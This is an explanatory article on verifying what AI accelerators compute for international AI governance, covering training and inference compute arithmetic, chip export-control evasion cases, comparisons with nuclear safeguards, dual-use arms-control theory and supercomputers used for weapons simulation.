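# General-purpose AI hardware and verifying what a chip is actually computing

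## What does it mean to verify what a chip is computing?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), workload verification means establishing what a computer chip, or a large group of chips, is computing or has computed. Developers build and run large AI models on accelerators (AI chips), which are processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Governments that want to regulate AI are interested in these chips because they are physical objects. Officials can count them, license their export and inspect the buildings that house them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. But accelerators are general-purpose. The same chip can run a chatbot, simulate the climate or train a new AI model, so officials cannot tell what a chip is computing just by locating it.

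Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The operator runs the chips and makes statements about them, and the verifier checks those statements. Under a treaty between two powers, each government might have to be both operator and verifier. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. For verification features built into the hardware itself, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

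### One operation, many uses

In AI work, an accelerator mainly multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply a matrix of n rows and k columns by a matrix of k rows and m columns, the chip matches every row of the first with every column of the second, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The result has n × m entries. Each entry requires k multiplications and about k additions, so the multiplication takes about 2nkm floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit engineers use to measure the size of a computation. Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that step as two FLOP, as do most chip specifications.

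The entries of the result do not depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can work on them at once. Larger matrices also need less data per calculation. If n, k and m all double, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data only fourfold. Fetching numbers from memory is slow compared with multiplying them, so a chip working on large matrices spends less of its time waiting for data. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers then at Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason engineers build AI models out of matrix multiplications.

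Matrix arithmetic is much older than AI, however. Engineers who model the airflow over a wing or the heat in a furnace often use matrices too, to solve huge systems of linear equations. The chip processes whatever tables the software supplies, with no label to show whether the numbers stand for words or air pressure. When the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat adopted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the trade outlet TeleInfoToday listed engineering simulation, chip design and drug design among the platform's uses, alongside generative AI.

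### Training and inference

A language model consists largely of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in a series of matrices, or layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a row of numbers. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies these rows by each layer's matrix in turn, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. It uses only forward passes and does not change the weights.

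Training changes the weights, which requires a backward pass. The software measures the error between the model's prediction and the actual next token. It then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

The cost of both activities follows from the matrix formula. Let n be the number of tokens and let k × m be the size of one layer's matrix, which is also the number of parameters in it. The forward pass takes 2nkm FLOP, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size: one shows how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other shows how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs in order to carry on to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token. In total:

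- training: about 6 × parameters × tokens
- inference: about 2 × parameters × tokens

EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, calculates the computation used in training as the number of chips times the speed each one reaches times the length of the run. An outsider can use this equation to convert between a model's size and the hardware needed to train it. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still teach the factor of 6, meaning about six operations per parameter per training token, in their University of Washington course.

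The formula is a rule of thumb. It omits most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another, and that computation grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates that in a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention becomes the larger part of the work only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds operations that the formula does not count. Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward to forward work at two to one for most layers, but three to one when the model processes few examples at a time. A verifier who applies the formula to an operator's figures can therefore expect only a rough match.

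A chip that sustains an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 such chips to finish in that time. If the model has 500 billion parameters, each training token takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, and the run processes about 33 trillion tokens.

Now suppose the operator spends the same hundred days serving users with a finished model of the same size. Each token takes 10^12 FLOP, a third as much as in training, so the 29,000 chips could process about 100 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 million every second. The real number would be lower, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory and does not sustain its training speed. The operator can switch between training and serving without moving a chip or replacing a cable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does this daily. According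 to its system overview, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all its nodes (groups of chips) serve users at peak hours, and some switch to research and training at night. An inspector who counts the 29,000 chips therefore learns the most that the operator could have computed, which is useful, but not what it did compute.

### Where, who and what

Where a chip is, who is using it, and what it is running are separate questions. Location verification addresses only the first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise lists location and application as separate things one could verify.

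In March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, as Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. At a Malaysian data centre their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. The engineers loaded the data, and the company later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the parameters of a model. Because the servers never left Malaysia, even a perfect location check would have found the chips where they were supposed to be, without showing what they were computing.

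The same check would have given no hint of who the user was. On paper, the customer was a company registered in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The data centre had asked for a Malaysian entity instead of the Singaporean subsidiary the developer had used before, because both companies thought it might attract less scrutiny. The arrangement also did not clearly break local rules. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the trade ministry said that servers with AI chips are not controlled goods under Malaysian law, and that it was looking into whether anyone had breached domestic regulations.

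Knowing who is using a chip does not establish what it is computing either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a deal in which the site (Jakarta), the number of chips (2,304) and the customer (INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up) are all known. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health and says it does no research with military applications, but outsiders have only its word for that. Governments with intelligence services face a similar limit. The journalist Chiacu reported that in July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios named the chips that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used and the country where it had used them, but described their purpose only as "likely to train its AI models".

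American export law has begun to move from the first of these questions to the next. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, explained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether it could police the renting of chips abroad. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipment. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it buys, not on whether it uses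 the chips to train a model, serve one or design a bridge.

### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. It divides the problem into parts, starting from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert uranium and other nuclear material to weapons. Organisations first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier then checks that the declared uses are true and permitted, and that the operator has left nothing out. Each of these checks splits in two, which gives four claims to test.

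| What the verifier must establish | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place as declared (subgoal 1.A) | Declare a climate simulation and train a model instead |
| The declared work obeys the rules (1.B) | Declare truthfully that a model is serving users, and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval |
| The known chips did no other large job (2.A) | Declare 60 days of work out of 100 and use the rest for a secret run |
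| There are no large hidden clusters (2.B) | Build an unlisted data centre, or scatter chips over many small sites |

If all four claims hold, the operator cannot have committed a large-scale violation. Separating the claims makes it clear what each kind of evidence is good for. Repeating part of a declared computation (re-execution) helps to check whether that work took place, but it cannot rule out a different job on nearby chips that are supposedly idle. Tracking where chips are helps to show that none have gone to a hidden site, but it contributes very little to the other three claims.

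A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of secret jobs on known chips. The operator will then fill in its declarations honestly and run the secret job, so the real detection rate will be close to 20%. Baker and colleagues note one exception, in which an operator combines several small violations, each below the threshold for its category, into a large one. They suggest setting the thresholds lower, for instance at half, to leave a margin.

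The framework covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The 29,000-chip run is well within that definition. The framework gives no assurance about a few dozen chips running a dangerous model that someone else has already trained.

### What the operator may keep secret

An inspector could check a workload by copying and examining everything in the chips' memory, but operators would refuse, often for good reasons. A model's weights may have cost a fortune to train, and they are small enough to carry. In the Malaysian case, they were part of a few hundred gigabytes of files. A competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. The code contains the methods that keep a company ahead of its rivals. The usage data belong partly to customers, who may have entered medical questions or contracts.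 An operator that refuses may be hiding a violation or protecting its business and customers, and the inspector cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that states fear others will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems. This is an example of what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to show its compliance would make it less secure.

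Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which clusters much less sensitive than a record of what those clusters did, because the list contains no weights or algorithms. An enemy could use the list to pick military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear-weapon bases were. So the facts that operators can most easily disclose, such as the addresses of their data centres, reveal the least about workloads.

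The verifier may have secrets as well. Harack notes that a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who sees the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it while defeating its purpose. Most of the technical proposals therefore try to keep both sides' material secret. Software that both parties have inspected would run on hardware that both trust, examine the operator's data, and release only a short result, such as pass or fail.

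## Why does holding enriched uranium reveal more than holding AI chips?

Much of the thinking about AI verification, including the four claims above, comes from nuclear inspection. But nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal about what a state is doing from the kind and amount of material it holds, an advantage that data-centre inspectors lack.

### Enrichment and its civilian uses

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in mass. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), nuclear power stations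 run on LEU, typically at 3% to 5%. Weapon designers usually want HEU at about 90%.

Enrichment levels of 4%, 20% and 90% are closer together than they look. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant kept all 7 and removed only uranium-238, it would reach 4% with 175 atoms left, 20% with 35 left and 90% with about 8 left. At 20%, it would already have removed 965 of the 992 atoms that have to go. Real plants lose some uranium-235 on the way, but the pattern is similar. Low-enriched uranium therefore still carries some risk, because a state with the right equipment can enrich it further, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). An inspector can still measure how enriched a sample is, but an AI accelerator has no comparable property to measure.

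HEU has few civilian uses. The main ones have been fueling research reactors, which make neutrons for experiments, and producing molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals use in millions of diagnostic procedures a year. Of about 220 research reactors, 171 started with HEU cores. By about 2020 operators had converted 71 of these to LEU and shut down 28, leaving 72 on HEU, according to IAEA figures that NucNet reported. A separate count by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) of reactors converted or closed worldwide has since reached 111.

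Medical isotope production has moved further away from HEU. Around 2000, molybdenum-99 producers used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year. All the major ones have now switched to LEU, according to *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Each conversion makes the world's remaining HEU easier to interpret, because it removes an innocent explanation. In 2000, a government could plausibly say it needed HEU for medical isotopes, but it would struggle to make that case today.

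### Counting to 25 kilograms

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The others must accept IAEA safeguards, a form of bookkeeping backed by measurement. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples. They then work out a balance:

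material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 60 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 10 kg and ships 5 kg. It should now hold 65 kg. If inspectors find 64.9 kg, the difference may be a weighing error. If they find 40 kg, 25 kg is missing. The IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need more enrichment first, the figure is 75 kg. An unexplained loss is itself cause for alarm, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb or work out what the government intends.

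The method is weaker in large plants that process tonnes of powder or liquid, where measurement errors alone can approach a significant quantity. Inspectors there rely more on seals and cameras. But there is not much HEU to watch outside the nuclear-armed states. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that states without nuclear weapons held about 4 tonnes at the start of 2025, all of it under safeguards. That is at most 160 significant quantities. Governments work to remove even less than one significant quantity. In 2026 American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff packed and shipped the last 13.5 kg of uranium from a Venezuelan reactor that had been idle since the early 1990s, as Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reported.

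This kind of accounting works because making a bomb uses up material. A state has to remove uranium from its declared stock or enrich it further, and either step means the stock no longer matches the records. A data centre still has all its chips after a forbidden training run, so counting them before and after would not reveal the run.

### Where uranium accounting stops

A gap in the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards to fuel naval reactors, such as those in submarines, because the agreement forbids nuclear explosives but not every military use. The state must make an arrangement with the IAEA that covers, as far as possible, how much material it withdraws and for how long. Inspectors do not check the material in the usual way until it returns to peaceful use. The gap exists because navies do not want outsiders to examine a submarine's reactor or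 learn its movements, which is much the same reason that data-centre operators refuse inspection. Brazil and Australia, which have no nuclear weapons but plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA on such arrangements.

Uranium in a submarine is therefore similar to a chip in a closed data centre. Other governments know who has it, but they largely have to trust the owner about its use.

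Safeguards also leave out most of the HEU in nuclear-armed states. IPFM estimates the world's stock of unirradiated HEU at 1,240 tonnes, of which about 1,100 tonnes is in weapons or available for them. International safeguards cover the 4 tonnes already mentioned and 3.8 tonnes in France, or about 0.6% of the total. They don't cover even the 501 kg that Britain has declared civilian. The United States breaks no rule by holding hundreds of tonnes. Possession of HEU is therefore incriminating only when the holder has promised not to build weapons and has no accepted use for the material.

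### Millions of chips, thousands of purposes

The five largest AI chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, accelerators designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

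These figures are outsiders' estimates, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. To compare different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example were H100s, the difference between those two figures would be enough for about 45 such training runs.

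The leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI that total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were probably in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five used roughly 38%. That analysis puts the share at under half, with wide uncertainty. Many of the other chips rank posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers, generate images and sound, or run models for biology and robotics. Some government laboratories use accelerators to simulate nuclear weapons.

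Leading developers also use their chips for more than one purpose. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research, including training. The owner of a chip is also not necessarily its user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Every new application gives owners another innocent explanation for holding chips, which is the opposite of the trend for HEU.

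### Why a stockpile of chips proves so little

A fact is evidence of cheating only if it is more likely when someone is cheating than when nobody is. Suppose a verifier believes that 5% of the states under safeguards have a secret weapons programme. Suppose also that inspectors would find undeclared HEU in 90% of those states and in 1% of the others. A find then raises the probability of a weapons programme from 5% to 83%:

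0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Suppose that 5% of large cloud companies are secretly training a forbidden model. All of these companies own thousands of accelerators, but so do, say, 95% of the honest ones. Finding the chips at a company raises the probability that it is training such a model from 5% to about 5.2%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast with uranium does not depend on them, because it comes from the number of honest owners.

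The example compares hidden uranium with chips that a company holds openly, so it slightly understates how much holding chips can reveal. If an agreement required owners to register their accelerators, an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation and a good reason to suspect another violation. But a company could also train a forbidden model on registered chips.

### Two scales for dual-use technology

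Political scientists have tried to explain why states manage to control some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the observation that almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot be what prevents agreement. They rank technologies on two scales:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Where it is low, a verifier needs more intrusive inspections.
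- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Where it is high, inspections do more damage, because an inspector who comes to check one thing can learn about many others.

States can often cope with a technology that is either hard to distinguish or highly integrated. When a technology is both, states cannot accept the inspections that would catch cheating. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

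A technology's position on the scales can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. It wanted inspections because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart from a distance. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

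Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies in 29 episodes, counting a technology again when its position changed. They devised the scales and placed the cases on them themselves, and found that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. For one of these, motor vehicles, they record no agreement but also no serious attempt at one. In another, biotechnology since 1953, states signed a treaty but without any means of verification.

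### Placing uranium and chips

On the first scale, Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as hard to distinguish. They are classifying the equipment that produces bomb material rather than the uranium itself, and the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon. Nuclear inspectors therefore started with the same problem that AI inspectors face, which is that knowing where equipment is doesn't reveal how it is used. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities unaided, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

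In this account, low integration made inspection acceptable. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their test because a chip is only a component of a weapon. But they say that most of the technologies they excluded would be indistinguishable and highly integrated, and they conclude that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". The following comparison applies their criteria to accelerators.

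| Criterion | Nuclear technology | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical difference between uses | None in the plant, but measurable in the uranium | None |
| Path from civilian to military use | Shared until the last steps | Shared, apart from code and data |
| Speed of conversion | Faster as bomb material builds up | Hours |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Very wide |
| Cost | High | Tens of thousands of dollars per chip, and falling per calculation |

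On these criteria, accelerators belong in the dead zone, more clearly than some of the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe put there. But one of their own cases makes the forecast less certain. Civilian industry uses chemicals everywhere, and a chemical weapons plant can look like an ordinary chemical plant. States still agreed to intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, after industry had pressed for limits to protect its trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, so inspections exposed little about other forces. By the same reasoning, governments might accept inspections at a data centre with only commercial customers but refuse them wherever the armed forces share the chips.

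### Are chips the new fissile material?

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes a case for copying nuclear safeguards. It points out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, weapons-grade uranium. Governments responded to that problem with the NPT and IAEA inspections, and by Shavit's count nine countries have nuclear weapons while 33 have nuclear power. Shavit argued that if inspectors could distinguish peaceful from military enrichment, they might also distinguish safe from dangerous training, because the largest training runs need many specialised chips and leave a large physical footprint. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so inspectors could start counting chips at a small number of factories.

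AI chips are analogous to centrifuges, but nuclear safeguards depend heavily on what centrifuges produce. Enriched uranium is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh and sample. Training on AI chips produces model weights, which, as Shavit acknowledged, people can copy undetectably and run on consumer hardware. Shavit also conceded that beneficial and criminal training need the same hardware. The number of chips already in circulation has become a bigger obstacle since 2023, when Shavit was concerned about hundreds of thousands of older chips that governments might be unable to find or modify.

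Inspectors can count AI chips as they count nuclear equipment, but they can't infer from the chips what they are used for. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) found precedents in other fields for many ways of detecting violations, including the IAEA's use of satellite images. But they judged that inspecting a data centre would probably not expose unauthorised training unless the chips kept some log of their activity. Shavit proposed having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, to give inspectors something to measure, as nuclear inspectors measure enrichment.

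Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies that states would resist opening such records to a rival. However, they deliberately hold monitoring technology constant, so their pessimism about AI assumes that inspectors must see secrets to check compliance. If inspectors could verify what a chip had computed without seeing the model or the data, the uses of chips would be easier to tell apart, and inspections would reveal fewer of their owners' secrets.

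## Which scientific and nuclear-weapons computing runs on AI accelerators?

The United States runs secret simulations of its nuclear warheads on computers with many accelerators. These computers could also train AI models, so any agreement about AI chips has to account for them.

### The fastest machines

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers since 1993. Owners submit their results on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows most of the calculation to be done at lower precision, which is closer to what AI software does. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the June 2026 results for both benchmarks in exaflops (10^18 FLOP per second). The top ten had not changed by November, according to TOP500 (2026).

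| Machine | Site | Main chips | 64-bit speed | Mixed-precision speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Center, Shenzhen, China | Chinese LX2 processors, no accelerators | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | AMD MI300A accelerators | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI250X accelerators | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | Intel processors and accelerators | 1.012 | 11.6 |
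| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia Grace Hopper | 1.000 | Outside the top four |

El Capitan is used for nuclear weapons work, while Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER mostly serve open science, such as climate and materials research. The type of chip does not show which kind of work a machine does. The Italian energy company Eni owns the sixth-fastest machine, HPC7, which has the same architecture and AMD accelerators as El Capitan. Before El Capitan switched to classified work, researchers used it for a prize-winning tsunami warning system (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design in the same data centre, is used for unclassified research, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025).

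NVIDIA counts its GPUs in 238 of the 500 machines on the June 2026 TOP500 list. The list is incomplete because owners choose whether to take part. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* notes that China's national laboratories do not submit results for their clusters. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists 18 systems for China and 163 for the United States. Much of that gap is probably due to Chinese reluctance to submit. LineShine ranked first the first time it appeared on the list.

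### What a weapons simulation computes

A weapons simulation divides a model of the warhead into a very large number of small cells, each with its own density, temperature, pressure and velocity. The program calculates how neighbouring cells affect one another over a tiny fraction of a second, updates the values, and repeats, following the explosion from the detonation of the chemical explosive to the release of nuclear energy.

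Finer detail takes much more computing. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many of them, and the program usually has to halve its time steps too, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Livermore describes El Capitan as an order-of-magnitude advance in modelling weapons, but by this arithmetic a computer ten times faster cannot quite halve the cell width in the same running time. Scientists also run the same simulation many times with slightly different assumptions to learn how uncertain the answer is.

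The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and none since, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Its warheads have aged, and engineers have replaced old parts with new ones that may differ in material or manufacture. Without test explosions to show whether an altered weapon still works, the laboratories have to calculate whether it would, using programs they check against old test results and smaller experiments. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". Computers could not have replaced tests much earlier. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, described the computing available in the 1980s as "extremely primitive".

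Simulation also supports new weapons. Livermore credits its computers and experiments with allowing the laboratories to design and certify "all-new weapons" without a nuclear test. It is now working on the W87-1, which will be the first modern American warhead made entirely from newly manufactured parts. An inspector who confirmed that El Capitan was simulating a warhead would therefore still not know whether the purpose was to keep an old warhead safe or to design a new one.

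### Which weapons programmes need fast computers?

In 1998 the US Department of Energy studied what other countries' nuclear programmes could gain from American computers. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarises the findings. Congress was concerned about machines rated at 2,000 to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which companies could sell to civilian customers in China and Russia without a licence.

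| Programme | What it could gain from faster computers |
|---|---|
| China | The most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests |
| India and Pakistan | More than before, because their tests in May 1998 had given them data to work with |
| Russia | Less, because it had tested so much already, though simulation could add confidence in its existing weapons |
| A new nuclear state | Very little, because personal computers are adequate for the simple designs it could probably build |

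The benefit depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. A simulation can give a precise but wrong answer, and scientists may need measurements from a real explosion to discover the mistake.

American officials disagreed about how much computers mattered to military power in general. The Commerce Department told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since many security applications ran well enough on hardware that nobody could control. The Defense Department, however, described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare in its list of critical technologies. When GAO asked Commerce for its evidence, Commerce provided one Stanford study from 1995. GAO also found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not determined how particular countries would use high-performance computers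 or what speeds those uses would require.

The top of that range, 7,000 MTOPS, is 7 billion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 is thousands of times faster, performing tens of trillions of 64-bit operations per second. Limits on AI chips would therefore do almost nothing to prevent a state from designing a first, crude bomb, and a handful of accelerators would exceed anything the 1998 study considered useful to China. The established nuclear powers, however, want the largest machines. The main difficulty for an AI agreement is that these governments own computers powerful enough to train large models and have good reasons to keep inspectors away from them.

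### Can numerical precision separate simulation from AI?

Simulation and AI have traditionally needed different kinds of arithmetic. As long as that holds, an inspector might tell them apart by looking at a machine's circuits or measuring which circuits are busy. Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits. AI models use 16-bit numbers, which hold about three digits, and increasingly use 8-bit numbers or 4-bit ones, which have only 16 possible values.

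Simulation needs the extra digits because it adds up small changes over many steps. If a cell starts at 2,048 degrees and warms by half a degree at each step, it should reach 2,548 degrees after 1,000 steps. But in a common 16-bit format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so the computer rounds 2,048.5 down to 2,048 at every step and the cell never warms. AI models can work with less precision because a small error in one weight among billions rarely matters, and training software can keep the most sensitive running totals at higher precision.

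Supercomputers differ widely in how much faster they run at low precision. LineShine, which has no accelerators, ran 3.6 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark as on the 64-bit one. For SoftBank's CHIE-4, the ratio was 24.4. If precision reliably separated weapons computers from AI computers, El Capitan, a weapons computer, should have a ratio near LineShine's. Its ratio is 9.2, a little above the 8.4 of Frontier, an open-science machine with an earlier generation of AMD accelerators.

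Scientific software can also make good use of low-precision circuits. In HPL-MxP, the computer finds a rough solution quickly at low precision, measures the remaining error at high precision, and corrects it until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit one. A method called the Ozaki scheme, after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, emulates 64-bit matrix multiplication directly. It works much like long multiplication. Suppose that a calculator can multiply only two-digit numbers, and someone needs 1,234 × 5,678. They can split each number in half and combine four small products:

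12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It cuts each 64-bit matrix into slices of short numbers, multiplies the slices on the circuits designed for AI, and adds the results. Eight slices per matrix give 64 possible products, but the software can skip 28 that are too small to affect the answer, leaving 36. The scheme therefore saves time if the low-precision circuits are more than 36 times as fast as the 64-bit ones, ignoring the time spent slicing and adding. Newer versions need fewer products.

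Chip designers have a commercial reason to rely on such methods, since 64-bit circuits take up space that AI customers would rather use for something else. Nvidia's B300, a chip aimed at AI, does 64-bit arithmetic at only a few percent of the speed of its predecessor, the B200, and Nvidia has added 64-bit emulation to its standard library for matrix arithmetic. On such a chip, a physics simulation and an AI model could both make heavy use of the same low-precision circuits.

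Emulation does not suit the many simulations that spend most of their time fetching scattered data from memory, because faster multiplication hardly helps them. On HPCG, a benchmark that imitates such simulations, El Capitan reaches 0.017 exaflops, about 1% of its Linpack speed. Los Alamos still plans to run some of its work on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers. Mission, its next weapons machine, will have 2,300 standalone CPUs alongside its accelerators, according to NVIDIA. Scattered memory use with little matrix multiplication would be some evidence of simulation, but an operator could imitate that pattern on part of a cluster to mislead an inspector.

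A CPU-only machine may also be fast enough to train a large model. At its mixed-precision benchmark speed, LineShine could perform 10^26 FLOP, the size of the training run in the earlier example, in about 146 days. The benchmark does not measure training speed, and real training might be much slower. But an agreement that counted only accelerators would leave out LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list. An operator could even disguise training as simulation by using 64-bit arithmetic, though on El Capitan that would probably take around nine times as long. Precision is therefore a useful clue about a workload, but too weak a clue to be the legal boundary between simulation and AI.

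### AI models inside the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories also use AI, so one machine may run both kinds of work. Venado, at Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which combine a CPU with an accelerator. In its first year, scientists used it for unclassified research on materials, disease and the electricity grid. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network and installed OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The move cut off several scientific projects but left the hardware unchanged. An inspector's finding in 2024 that Venado was used for open science would have been out of date a year later.

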